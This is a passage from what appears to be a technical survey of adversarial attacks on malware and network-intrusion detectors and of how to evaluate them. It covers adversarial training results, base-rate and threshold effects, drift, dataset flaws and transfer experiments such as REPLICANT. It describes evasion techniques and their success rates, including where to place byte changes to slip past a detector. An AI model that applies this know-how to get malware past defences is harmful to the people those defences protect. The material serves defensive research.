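The malware attacks had much less in common. PGD changed nearly all of the 24,222 features, and MoEvA2 changed only those that count how often each byte occurs. AIMED also changed the byte counts, but many of the other features it changed record which Windows functions a program imports. It altered 266 features in every example.

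Direction looks like the most useful of these clues, but it can't explain everything. The text attacks were as similar in direction as the botnet attacks, and closer in size, yet training on misspellings gave at most 31% of the possible gain against TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to coverage, because the misspelled examples clustered in a few places while TextFooler's were more spread out (by 72% on one measure for positive film reviews). The cosines also may not be comparable, because for text they come from the model's last hidden layer, where any two changes that flip the label may well point in similar directions.

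The evidence about the size of the attacks' changes is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes the botnet attacks as similar in size, but FENCE moved inputs about four times as far as PGD on Neris and Virut. For malware, it reports an average size of 42.26 with a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED, and an average of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2. MoEvA2's figures are impossible for 1,500 non-negative values, so the two standard deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few huge changes account for most of AIMED's average, and a typical change could be far smaller.

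### Limits of the comparison

The three cases differ in model type and training method, either of which could have affected the result, so comparing them doesn't show why one succeeded and another failed. For botnets, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained neural networks on fresh adversarial examples throughout. For text, they trained a language model normally for one pass and then on adversarial examples for four. For malware, they generated the examples once, added them to the original data and retrained a random forest.

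The botnet and malware experiments also used only one realistic attack each. FENCE follows the gradient of the same network that PGD attacks, so the two were likely to find similar weaknesses. PGD training might do much worse against an attack that uses no gradients, or one that an attacker builds from packets.

The malware comparison also put PGD at a disadvantage, because a random forest has no gradient. The team made the PGD examples on a neural network and used them to retrain the forest, so some of them may never have fooled the forest. This probably isn't the main reason for the failure, because the examples from MoEvA2 didn't help either, and MoEvA2 needs no gradient and could attack the forest directly. But a test on a neural malware detector would be fairer to PGD.

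### PDF detectors and the features an attacker must keep

Experiments on PDF malware show how much the result can depend on a detector's features, even when the training method stays the same. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested four detectors, all support vector machines. Two examine how the objects in a file refer to one another, and the other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses the file's content and properties, such as keywords and file size.

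Their main realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real PDF, then checks in a sandbox that the file is still malicious. For cheap training, they used an attack that changes features directly, with a penalty for moving far from the original. They repeatedly attacked each detector and retrained it on the successful examples. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find a version that evaded detection:

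| Detector | Features | No hardening | Feature-space training | Feature-space training with conserved features | EvadeML training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087, structure | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 961, structure | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 135, content | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 135, content | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |

Low-compute training provided 58% of the possible gain for SL2013, 71% for Hidost and all of it for the numerical version of PDFRate. Replacing PDFRate's numerical features with yes-or-no ones stopped EvadeML completely, without adversarial training. A defender may therefore gain more by changing the features than the training, at least against this attack.

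Conserved features are ones an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware, such as the entry that runs a script when someone opens the file. Tong and colleagues used an automated method to find eight such features in SL2013 and seven in Hidost, then prevented the feature-space attack from changing them. This closed most or all of the remaining gap. Choosing the features by hand was less reliable. Protecting only the JavaScript-related features gave SL2013 a score of 100% but Hidost only 53%, which was lower than Hidost's score with no features protected.

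A detector trained on one realistic attack could also fail badly against another. Detectors trained on EvadeML mostly scored 0% against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, while those trained in feature space with conserved features scored 100%. MalGAN produced feature lists instead of PDFs, though Tong and colleagues argue that adding the matching objects to a file would be easy. They also altered keywords in real PDFs to exploit a flaw in how PDFRate reads them. Against this attack, the numerical version trained on EvadeML scored 30%, while the one trained in feature space scored 100%.

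These results suggest that realistic examples are not always better for training. Training with EvadeML made the detectors resist the particular changes that EvadeML tends to make, while training with the broader feature-space attack exposed them to more kinds of change. Without conserved features, however, the broader training reduced the amount of ordinary malware that the detectors caught at low false positive rates.

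### Training on changes an attacker can make

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) found almost no benefit from gradient-based training for a commercial antivirus component. The component is a model that takes as input a report of what a program does in a sandbox, such as which files it opens and which commands it runs. The paper's own method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning to find changes that evade the model, then retrains the model on the results, and repeats this 15 times.

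The attacking program may add entries to a report or replace most kinds of entry, but may not delete any. It must also keep the report consistent, so if it renames a file in one place, it must rename that file everywhere. To test the finished model, the researchers trained a new attacking program from scratch and gave it programs held back from training. An average report had about 1,000 entries, and the researchers set the limit at 1,000 or 2,000 changes.

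| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

AutoRobust made nearly all of its changes to the reports, without rebuilding the programs. Running a program for 150 seconds after every change would have taken about seven years per training session, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that this favours defenders, who need only the features that a working program could produce, whereas an attacker needs the program itself. They also built a proof of concept and checked a few programs by hand to confirm that the malware still worked after the changes.

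AutoRobust's success and MoEvA2's failure suggest that training examples should imitate the attacker's actions as well as satisfy constraints on the features. Both methods produced feasible-looking features without building new programs. But MoEvA2 searched for any features that satisfied its constraints and ended up changing only byte counts, while AutoRobust made only changes that an attacker could make to a program's behaviour.

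The 0.0% applies only to those edits, because training and testing used the same list of allowed edits. An attacker who finds a new kind of edit may still evade detection. The test also covered only one model and three malware families, and the sandbox had no internet connection, so some programs may not have shown all their behaviour.

Researchers are still looking for easier substitutes for working malware variants. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) argues that making such variants is too slow and unpredictable when a new malware campaign has produced only a few samples. Phantomware takes a detector's internal representations of harmless files, shifts them in directions typical of malware, and trains the detector on the results. Rullo reports better detection of both new variants and adversarially altered malware. The shifted representations don't correspond to any real program, so a defender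 would still need to test the finished detector against working attacks.

### A test to run before trusting a cheap defence

A defender can test whether examples that take little compute to generate are likely to help before starting large-scale training. The test requires at least one realistic attack, because without one there is little basis for trusting the defence. It also requires separate sets of malicious files or flows for training and testing.

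1. **Make a small realistic set.** Attack about 100 malicious training files or flows that the detector catches, and check that the altered versions still work. At AIMED's speed this would take about 75 minutes.
2. **Compare the changes.** Run the cheap attack on the same files or flows and compare the direction, size and spread of the changes, as well as which features they affect. A cosine near 0.4, or little overlap in the most altered features, is a warning. A cosine near 0.9 is only a reason to continue, since the text attacks had that too.
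3. **Train three versions.** Train one normally, one on cheap examples and one on the same number of realistic examples. Attack each version afresh with the held-back test set. Reusing old adversarial examples can be very misleading, as MAPE's collapse under an adaptive attack showed.
4. **Calculate the share of the gain.** With 100 test cases, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about ten points. That is enough to distinguish the botnet result from the malware result, but not a share of 60% from one of 75%. If realistic training barely helps either, the share means little.
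5. **Change the examples if the share is low.** More examples of the same kind didn't help with text or malware. Conserved features, or a list of edits that an attacker could actually make, are more promising.
6. **Try a different realistic attack.** It should make different kinds of change from the one used in training. Compare detection of ordinary malware as well, at the false positive rate the operators would accept, because a detector can resist every attack simply by flagging too much.

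## Scoring a security classifier: false alarms, rare attacks and change over time

Image researchers usually report accuracy, which suits CIFAR-10 because the classes are balanced, one mistake is about as bad as another, and the test set never changes. A malware or intrusion detector meets none of these conditions, because nearly everything it checks is harmless, a missed attack and a false alarm have different consequences, and both attacks and ordinary software change over time.

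### One million files

Suppose a company's detector checks one million files, of which 0.1% are malicious. It flags 95% of the malicious files and one in every hundred harmless files (a false positive rate of 1%).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms (8.7%) are real, so analysts would have to work through more than ten false alarms for each real one. Yet the detector's accuracy is 99.0%, and a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

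The rates in this example are realistic. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on about 2.6 million files. It caught 94.48% of the malware in their test set at a 1% false positive rate.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of files that are malicious, d the detection rate (also called recall) and f the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

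On a test set that is half malware, the same detector would have a precision of 99.0%. On the million files, detecting every malicious file would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 49%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise precision to 90%.

The right share of malware for a test set depends on where the detector will work. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected estimates for Android that range from 6% to 18.8% of apps. They also tested how much the share matters, using MaMaDroid, a detector that looks at which functions in an app call which others. They trained it on apps from 2014, 90% of them malware, and tested it on apps from the next two years. Its F1 score was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.96 when 90% were. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

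$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The detector caught the same share of malware in both tests. Its score rose only because the second test had fewer harmless apps for it to flag by mistake.

### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each file a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers usually choose a false positive rate first, find the threshold that produces it on harmless files kept out of training, and then measure the detection rate at that threshold.

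Measuring a low false positive rate accurately requires a large test set. Joyce and colleagues say that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless files would produce ten false alarms on average, but a single test could easily produce five or fifteen by chance.

Summary scores such as AUC and F1 can hide false alarms. AUC covers every threshold, including many that produce far too many false alarms for practical use. F1 applies to one threshold, but it can stay almost the same while false alarms multiply. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the Android study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) retrained the DREBIN detector on data with 55% malware instead of about 10%. Its average F1 over four years of test data went from 0.50 to 0.51. Missed malware fell from 13,251 apps to 10,409, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053.

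The threshold also changes how often an attack succeeds. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports tests on PDFRate, a PDF malware detector. With the threshold at 0.45, the EvadeHC attack found an evasive version of every malicious file. Its success rate fell to 68% at a threshold of 0.40 and to 35% at 0.35, with no change to the model. PDFRate's makers had reported that thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 made little difference to accuracy. But when harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, a small change in accuracy can mean many more false alarms.

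Attack success rates can be a poor way to compare two detectors, because they normally count only the malware that each detector caught before the attack. Suppose detector A catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and an attack gets 450 of those through, a success rate of 50%. Detector B catches only 600, and the attack gets 240 of those through, a rate of 40%. Under attack, A still catches 450 files and B only 360, even though the attack's success rate is lower against B.

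*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) makes its comparison fair by setting every detector to the same false positive rate and attacking only the malware that all of them detect. This excludes malware that at least one detector misses, much as Li and colleagues' filter excluded the harder images, so the paper also reports detection of unaltered malware.

A commercial product may have more than one threshold. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, as far as outsiders can infer it. The product first compares each file with known malware, then scores files that don't match with a static model. It clears files that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends those in between to a sandbox. An experiment with a single threshold could count a file as having evaded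 detection when the real product would have run it and watched what it did.

### Errors in one direction

An untargeted image attack counts any wrong label as a success, but a malware author needs malware to be labeled harmless. If CIFAR-10's six animal classes stood for malware and its four vehicle classes for harmless files, only 24 of the 90 possible mistakes would label an animal as a vehicle. A model that made all 90 equally often would therefore make a mistake useful to the malware author 27% of the time it was wrong. The real share is probably lower, because models tend to confuse classes that look alike.

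Overall accuracy under attack causes the same problem on security data, because it mixes missed malware with false alarms. A clearer evaluation alters only malicious inputs and reports the share that evade detection alongside the false positive rate on ordinary harmless inputs.

Some attackers might want false alarms, perhaps to make analysts stop trusting a detector. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies both altered malware and harmless files altered so that a detector flags them. A single success rate for these two different attacks would be hard to interpret.

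Defences can also cause false alarms. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) tested several defences with over 1,000 queries each, varying the share of adversarial examples. Veto voting, in which one of several models can overrule the rest, had a much higher false positive rate than most of the other defences. The paper describes such defences as unsuitable for malware detection because they would often flag users' harmless files as malware.

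### Detectors go out of date

A frog picture taken in 2009 still shows a frog, so researchers can reuse the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and compare results across years. But malware authors keep writing new programs, and makers of ordinary software keep adopting new tools. This change in the data, called drift, makes a detector worse over time even if nobody attacks it with adversarial examples.

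Many malware studies miss the effect of change over time because they split their data at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, researchers divide the data into ten parts and test on each part after training on the other nine. A detector in actual use can learn only from the past, but here the training data include programs newer than some of the test programs, and often close relatives of the test malware.

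Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Malicious and harmless files must come from the same period, or the detector may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in actual use. The share in the training set can be different.

They trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. Kan and colleagues extended the test period to the end of 2018, using 259,230 apps in total. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN. The figures are F1 scores.

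| Detector | Test period | Cross-validation | Time-ordered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DREBIN | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

The last column gives the area under time (AUT), which averages the monthly scores:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_1(k+1)+F_1(k)}{2}$$

Here N is the number of months and F₁(k) is the score in month k. The first and last months count half as much as the others. An average over four years can hide a steep decline, so Kan and colleagues also calculated AUT for shorter periods. DREBIN's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two.

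The original conclusion that DeepDrebin resists drift better than DREBIN did not hold in the longer test. DeepDrebin's AUT was 0.64 against DREBIN's 0.58 over two years, but the two were about equal over four.

Retraining helps, but someone has to label the new apps. Retraining DREBIN every month on all the new apps raised its AUT from 0.50 to 0.79 and required 201,490 labels. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions raised its AUT to 0.63, nearly half the improvement, and required 1,993 labels.

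Drift also varies by file type. Kan and colleagues found much less of it in Windows programs and PDFs than in Android apps. Their PDF detector had an AUT of 0.97, though the test lasted only ten weeks, which may be too short for drift to show.

An attack study that splits its training and test data at random tests a better detector than most attackers would face. Even without adversarial changes, some of a malware author's new programs would probably get past a detector that is a year or two old.

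### Ten pitfalls, and a boxplot

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls:

- Sampling bias: the data do not represent real conditions.
- Label inaccuracy: some labels are wrong, or become wrong later.
- Data snooping: training uses information that would not be available in practice, such as files from the future.
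- Spurious correlations: the model learns an accident of the dataset instead of signs of an attack.
- Biased parameter selection: the researchers tune settings, such as the threshold, on the test set.
- Inappropriate baseline: the paper makes no proper comparison with existing or simpler methods.
- Inappropriate performance measures: for example, accuracy alone when attacks are rare.
- Base rate fallacy: the authors overlook how many false alarms a low false positive rate can cause.
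- Lab-only evaluation: nobody tries the system in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits.
- Inappropriate threat model: the evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself.

Every paper had at least three of these problems. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping affected 73%. Arp and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so the true figures may be higher.

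Their own experiment with DREBIN shows several pitfalls. They first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but its detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so it missed about four times as much malware. It had partly learned to recognise the store, since one of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless was the web address of Google Play.

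Another of their experiments concerned Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input and reproduce unfamiliar input poorly. Kitsune computes 115 features for every packet and passes them through 12 autoencoders, whose outputs go to a final autoencoder. Its developers had tested it on 119 minutes of traffic from a small network of PCs and household devices. The Mirai malware started to spread during that time.

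Arp and colleagues compared it with the boxplot method, a standard way to find outliers, using a single feature: the number of packets in a ten-second window. They took the first and third quartiles of this number in clean traffic, Q₁ and Q₃, and flagged any window outside the range

$$\big[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)\,\big]$$

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 0.1% false positives | Detection at 0.0% false positives |
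|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Boxplot method | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The simple method did better because the attack was so conspicuous. When it began, after 74 minutes, the number of packets changed sharply and all harmless traffic seemed to stop. This dataset therefore can't justify Kitsune's complexity. It would also be a poor choice for an evasion study, since an altered attack could evade Kitsune and still be obvious from the number of packets. Arp and colleagues say the result doesn't mean that a boxplot would catch Mirai on a real network, where the attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic, or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks.

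### What intrusion datasets contain

Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, examined 89 public datasets and found that such flaws are common. Most of the datasets contain traffic that researchers generated in a laboratory, which tends to be simpler than real traffic. Researchers who record real traffic have to remove private information, often including packet contents. Some denial-of-service attacks in public datasets would not have disrupted their targets.

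Labels in security datasets are much less certain than those in image datasets. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, but even experts may disagree about whether a connection is malicious, and traffic that is normal on one network may indicate an attack on another. Dataset makers often label traffic by the time of the attack and the addresses involved, which produces errors because an infected computer also sends harmless traffic.

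Many intrusion datasets have no official split, so different teams' results aren't comparable, as with mini-ImageNet. A random split also brings back the problem of training on data newer than the test data. Goldschmidt and Chudá also point out that comparing detectors fairly requires a fixed dataset, but such a dataset becomes less realistic every year. Image researchers largely avoid this conflict.

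### EMBER2024 and its evasive malware

EMBER2024 is split by time, so classifiers are tested on newer files than those they were trained on. It contains 3.2 million Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing, with the same number of files from each week. Joyce and colleagues publish features instead of the files, so anyone who wants to test a realisable attack has to download the files from VirusTotal.

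The dataset also has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first, but that at least five unrelated products detected a month or more later. Here is how a decision-tree detector did on three groups of malware, each combined with the same 303,000 harmless files:

| Malware in the test | Malware as a share of all files | Area under precision-recall curve |
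|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 50% | 0.997 |
| 75 families absent from the training set | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold moves. The area under it depends on how rare malware is, so the three scores are not strictly comparable. Random guessing would score about 0.50 in the first row and 0.02 in the last. Rarity can't be the main reason for the low score on the challenge set, because malware was even rarer in the test on new families and the detector did much better there. But rarity could explain much of the drop from 0.997 to 0.899, which Joyce and colleagues attribute to the new families.

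The ordinary AUC on the challenge set was 0.954, which would look respectable on its own.

The challenge set is valuable for testing a defence because its files got past real products. A detector trained on artificial adversarial examples should do better on it than one without such training. However, all the labels depend on antivirus products, so a malicious file that every product still missed when VirusTotal scanned it again would be labelled harmless.

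### EXE-Bench

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same 2017 dataset and gave each four scores between 0 and 1:

- Performance is the F1 score on test files from the same period as the training files. Where possible, they set the threshold at a 1% false positive rate.
- Stability over time is the average F1 score, at the same threshold, on files from 2019 to 2022.
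- Robustness is based on how many altered malicious programs the detector still catches as the number of changed or added bytes grows. The attacks keep the programs working.
- Speed is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average number of seconds needed to classify a file without a graphics card.

The overall score is the average of the four. These are the results for four of the detectors:

| Detector | Input | Performance | Over time | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
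|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | Computed features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 | File drawn as a grey picture | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The decision trees, which use features designed by experts, came first on everything except speed. On the ordinary test set, ResNet18, an image classifier adapted to malware, had the fifth-best performance score of the 30 detectors, ahead of BBDnn, which came second overall. Someone who had looked only at that test set would have preferred ResNet18 to BBDnn. But ResNet18 did poorly on later files, and even the weakest attacks, which changed a few kilobytes at most, defeated it. Ponte and colleagues strongly advise against using image-based detectors in practice.

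The overall ranking depends on giving the four scores equal weight. If speed were left out, one detector would rise from 22nd place to 4th. BBDnn's robustness may be partly accidental, because it reads only 100 KB of each file and would miss some of the added bytes. An attacker who knew this could put the changes in the part BBDnn reads.

The scores over time are also uncertain, because they rely on the creation dates recorded in the files, which malware authors can fake. Ponte and colleagues weight each period by its number of files, whereas AUT gives nearly every month equal weight. If a detector scored 0.9 in a month with 1,000 files and 0.1 in a month with ten, AUT would be 0.50 and the weighted average 0.89. AUT exaggerates the effect of the small month, but the weighted average could hide a real, sharp drop in the detector's performance in a month with few available files.

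EXE-Bench includes no adversarially trained detectors, because training them would have taken too long. The fastest earlier method needed 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than 300,000 files, less than half the number in EXE-Bench's training set. The ranking therefore can't show how adversarial training, the most used defence on CIFAR-10, would compare with well-designed features.

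## Repeating the transfer experiment on security data

Li and colleagues found that a vision transformer was the best surrogate on photographs, but left open whether this holds for malware or network traffic. Finding out requires repeating the transfer experiment with security classifiers in place of the image models. The results go in the same kind of table, but files and traffic need several checks that photographs don't.

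### What the attacker knows and can change

The experimenter should first write down what the attacker knows, such as the detector's features, training data or model type. They should also record whether the detector returns a score or only a label, and how many queries the attacker may send. They should then list the allowed changes. These should be edits to a program for malware and changes to packets for traffic.

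An experiment that has to stay in feature space can at least avoid changing features the attacker doesn't control. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) does this, but notes that fully valid traffic would need further constraints.

Every attack in a comparison should have the same list of changes to choose from. Otherwise one attack may win because it has better changes available, not because it selects them better. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in *REPLICANT*, and they gave nearly all the Android attacks they compared the same stock of code fragments.

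### Splitting the data

Training files should be older than test files, as in any realistic test of a detector. A transfer experiment also needs separate training files for the surrogates and the targets, since sharing them would effectively give the attacker the defender's data.

McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They split each training year's apps in half, with one half for surrogates and the other for targets, and tested on malware from the year after the target's training data.

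The attack succeeded more often on newer malware. Its success rate was 70.0% on malware from the target's training year, 78.7% on malware from the following year and 89.4% on malware from the year after that. A random split would have made the detectors look safer than they were. Stricter labeling also raised the success rate. The main experiment counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products flagged it. When the team required four, the average success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%.

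Duplicates are another reason to distrust a random split, because copies of one record can end up in both training and test data. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) found that 41% of the rows in N-BaIoT, a common dataset of traffic from household devices, were exact duplicates. They removed the duplicates and any feature that could separate attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly on its own.

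### Varying the surrogate and the target

To test whether transformers make better surrogates, an experimenter has to vary the surrogate while holding the target fixed, then repeat this for other targets. The experimenter also has to train several independent copies of each type of model, whereas Li and colleagues used only one ViT.

A single surrogate can make a target look safe when it isn't. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers all 3,540 surrogate-target pairs among 60 detectors of faked images. A low success rate from one surrogate, or a low average over many, sometimes hid weaknesses that another surrogate exposed. For one attack, the surrogate and target mainly needed to share a backbone, while for another they needed to share training data. It therefore makes sense to report the most successful surrogate for each target as well as the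 average.

### Checking that altered programs still work

Many Android studies check only that an altered app installs or starts. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) tested whether altered apps also kept their behaviour. They used software to operate each original app and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, and recorded which security-related system functions each version called. An altered app failed if it crashed, ran code that was supposed to stay inactive, or no longer called a function that the original had called.

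| Attack | Installed | Ran without errors | Kept its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The second row covers the attack in which every altered app had evaded the detector. When Scano and colleagues ran the original code, it produced four apps out of 100 for the DREBIN detector and none for Sec-SVM, and none of the four worked. They fixed two faults in the software to get the results in the table, which gives 32 working apps where their text gives 38. So the attack is possible, but a study that only installs the altered apps can greatly overstate how many are usable.

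AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN 84% of the time on one dataset. Scano and colleagues multiplied this by the share of apps that kept their behaviour and got about 48%. This is correct only if apps that evade the detector are as likely to keep their behaviour as the others. It would be better to test every evading app and count only those that still behave as before.

Fifty apps is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 28 out of 50 is 42% to 69%, so the corrected success rate could be from about 36% to 58%.

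### Sampling error and controls

For a rate p measured on n samples, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 400 of 1,000 altered files evade a detector, the measured evasion rate is 40%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/1,000), or about 3.0 percentage points, which gives a confidence interval of about 37% to 43%. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take 4,000 files.

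Comparing two attacks on the same files is more precise than this suggests. Suppose attack A evades the detector with 400 of the 1,000 files and attack B with 440. Treated as separate samples, the four-point difference has a margin of ±4.3 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose the two attacks agree on most files, with only A succeeding on 30 and only B on 70. The margin is then

$$\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

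with b = 30 and c = 70, which comes to ±1.9 points. B is then very likely the better attack against that detector. Researchers who publish the outcome for each file let others do this calculation.

None of these margins accounts for variation from retraining. McFadden and colleagues repeated everything with ten random seeds, which changed both the training split and the networks' starting weights. They reported an average success rate of 78.8% ± 1.2 points across seeds.

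Two controls take almost no extra work: measuring the error rate on unaltered inputs, and testing random changes of the same size as the attack's. Nassiri and colleagues used the second. On one traffic dataset, with a small budget, their attack fooled the TabICL model 35.1 percentage points more often than random changes did. At the largest budget, the difference was 0.6 points. The attack's raw success rate was high at that budget, but almost any change of that size would have worked.

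### Comparing the ranking with the image ranking

Once the table is complete, the experimenter can compute the rank correlation between the models' order on images and their order on security data. With only six models, a random order would give a correlation of 0.83 or higher about 3% of the time, so a much lower value is weak evidence that the ranking carries over.

The claim that transformers are better surrogates should be tested separately. If it holds on security data, transformers should beat the alternatives against most targets, including targets that aren't transformers, and should still do so after retraining. If the image ranking fails this test, it may still be correct for images.

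### REPLICANT: transferring a method of attack

REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to get Android malware past detectors. It chooses which harmless code to add to an app and when to submit the app to the target detector, which returns only a label. McFadden and colleagues trained it on surrogate detectors and then used it against targets not used in training. They combined seven types of detector, three feature sets and two training years to get 42 surrogates and 42 targets, or 1,764 surrogate-target pairs.

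They compared two kinds of transfer. In one, REPLICANT carried its learned policy over to the target and could submit each app up to 20 times, changing it between submissions. In the other, it altered each app until the surrogate was fooled, and the team then tried the finished app on the target once. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| What differs, apart from the training files | Learned policy | Finished samples |
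|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.6 | 59.4 |
| Training year | 96.6 | 59.4 |
| Type of detector | 87.4 | 44.7 |
| Features | 78.8 | 42.5 |
| All three | 73.0 | 41.3 |
| Average of all combinations | 78.8 | 43.3 |

On average, transferring the policy succeeded 35.5 percentage points more often than transferring finished samples, a relative increase of 82%. Image studies usually measure the transfer of finished samples, so their rates can badly understate the danger from an attacker who can try again. For example, when everything differed, finished samples evaded the DRMD detector only 4.2% of the time, which would look like strong resistance, but the learned policy succeeded 41.1% of the time.

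The 82% reflects extra tries as well as learning, because the learned attacker had up to 20 tries and the attacker using finished samples had one. An attacker who chose changes and submission times at random, also with up to 20 tries, succeeded 59.4% of the time, compared with 43.3% for finished samples. The learned policy overtook the finished samples within three queries on average, so its advantage would probably disappear against a detector that allowed only one. A closer comparison would give the attacker using finished samples 20 different versions of each app.

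The rates also apply only to malware that all seven detectors caught before the attack. Without any attack, detectors trained on 2021 apps missed an average of 63.8% of the malware from 2022, so the test covered a minority that was fairly easy to detect. The team used code fragments meant to leave an app's behaviour unchanged and calculated each fragment's effect on the features in advance, but they report no test of whether the altered apps ran. If only 64% kept their behaviour, as with the repaired attack in the DroidBreaker tests, the 78.8% rate would fall to about 50%, but the share that kept it could be higher or lower than 64%.

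McFadden and colleagues also used REPLICANT for adversarial training. After 15 rounds, a white-box version of REPLICANT succeeded 9.9% of the time, and the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues succeeded 16.3% of the time. Training on the Pierazzi attack instead left the success rates at 62.4% for REPLICANT and 35.6% for the Pierazzi attack. But the protection depended heavily on which code fragments were used in training. When the team trained detectors with half of the fragments and then gave the attacker all of them, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%.

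### FGSM and PGD on EMBER2018

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, report that single-step FGSM transfers better than ten-step PGD to a Windows malware detector. FGSM's highest success rate was 52.9%, and PGD's was 45.2%. They conclude that single-step attacks, which need less computation, are the better choice for testing detectors at scale.

The target was a random forest trained on 9,693 files from EMBER2018, each reduced to 30 features. The surrogate was a small neural network trained on labels the forest assigned. It was a poor copy, with 74.0% accuracy compared with the forest's 88.2%. The team tried eight budgets on 1,195 test files.

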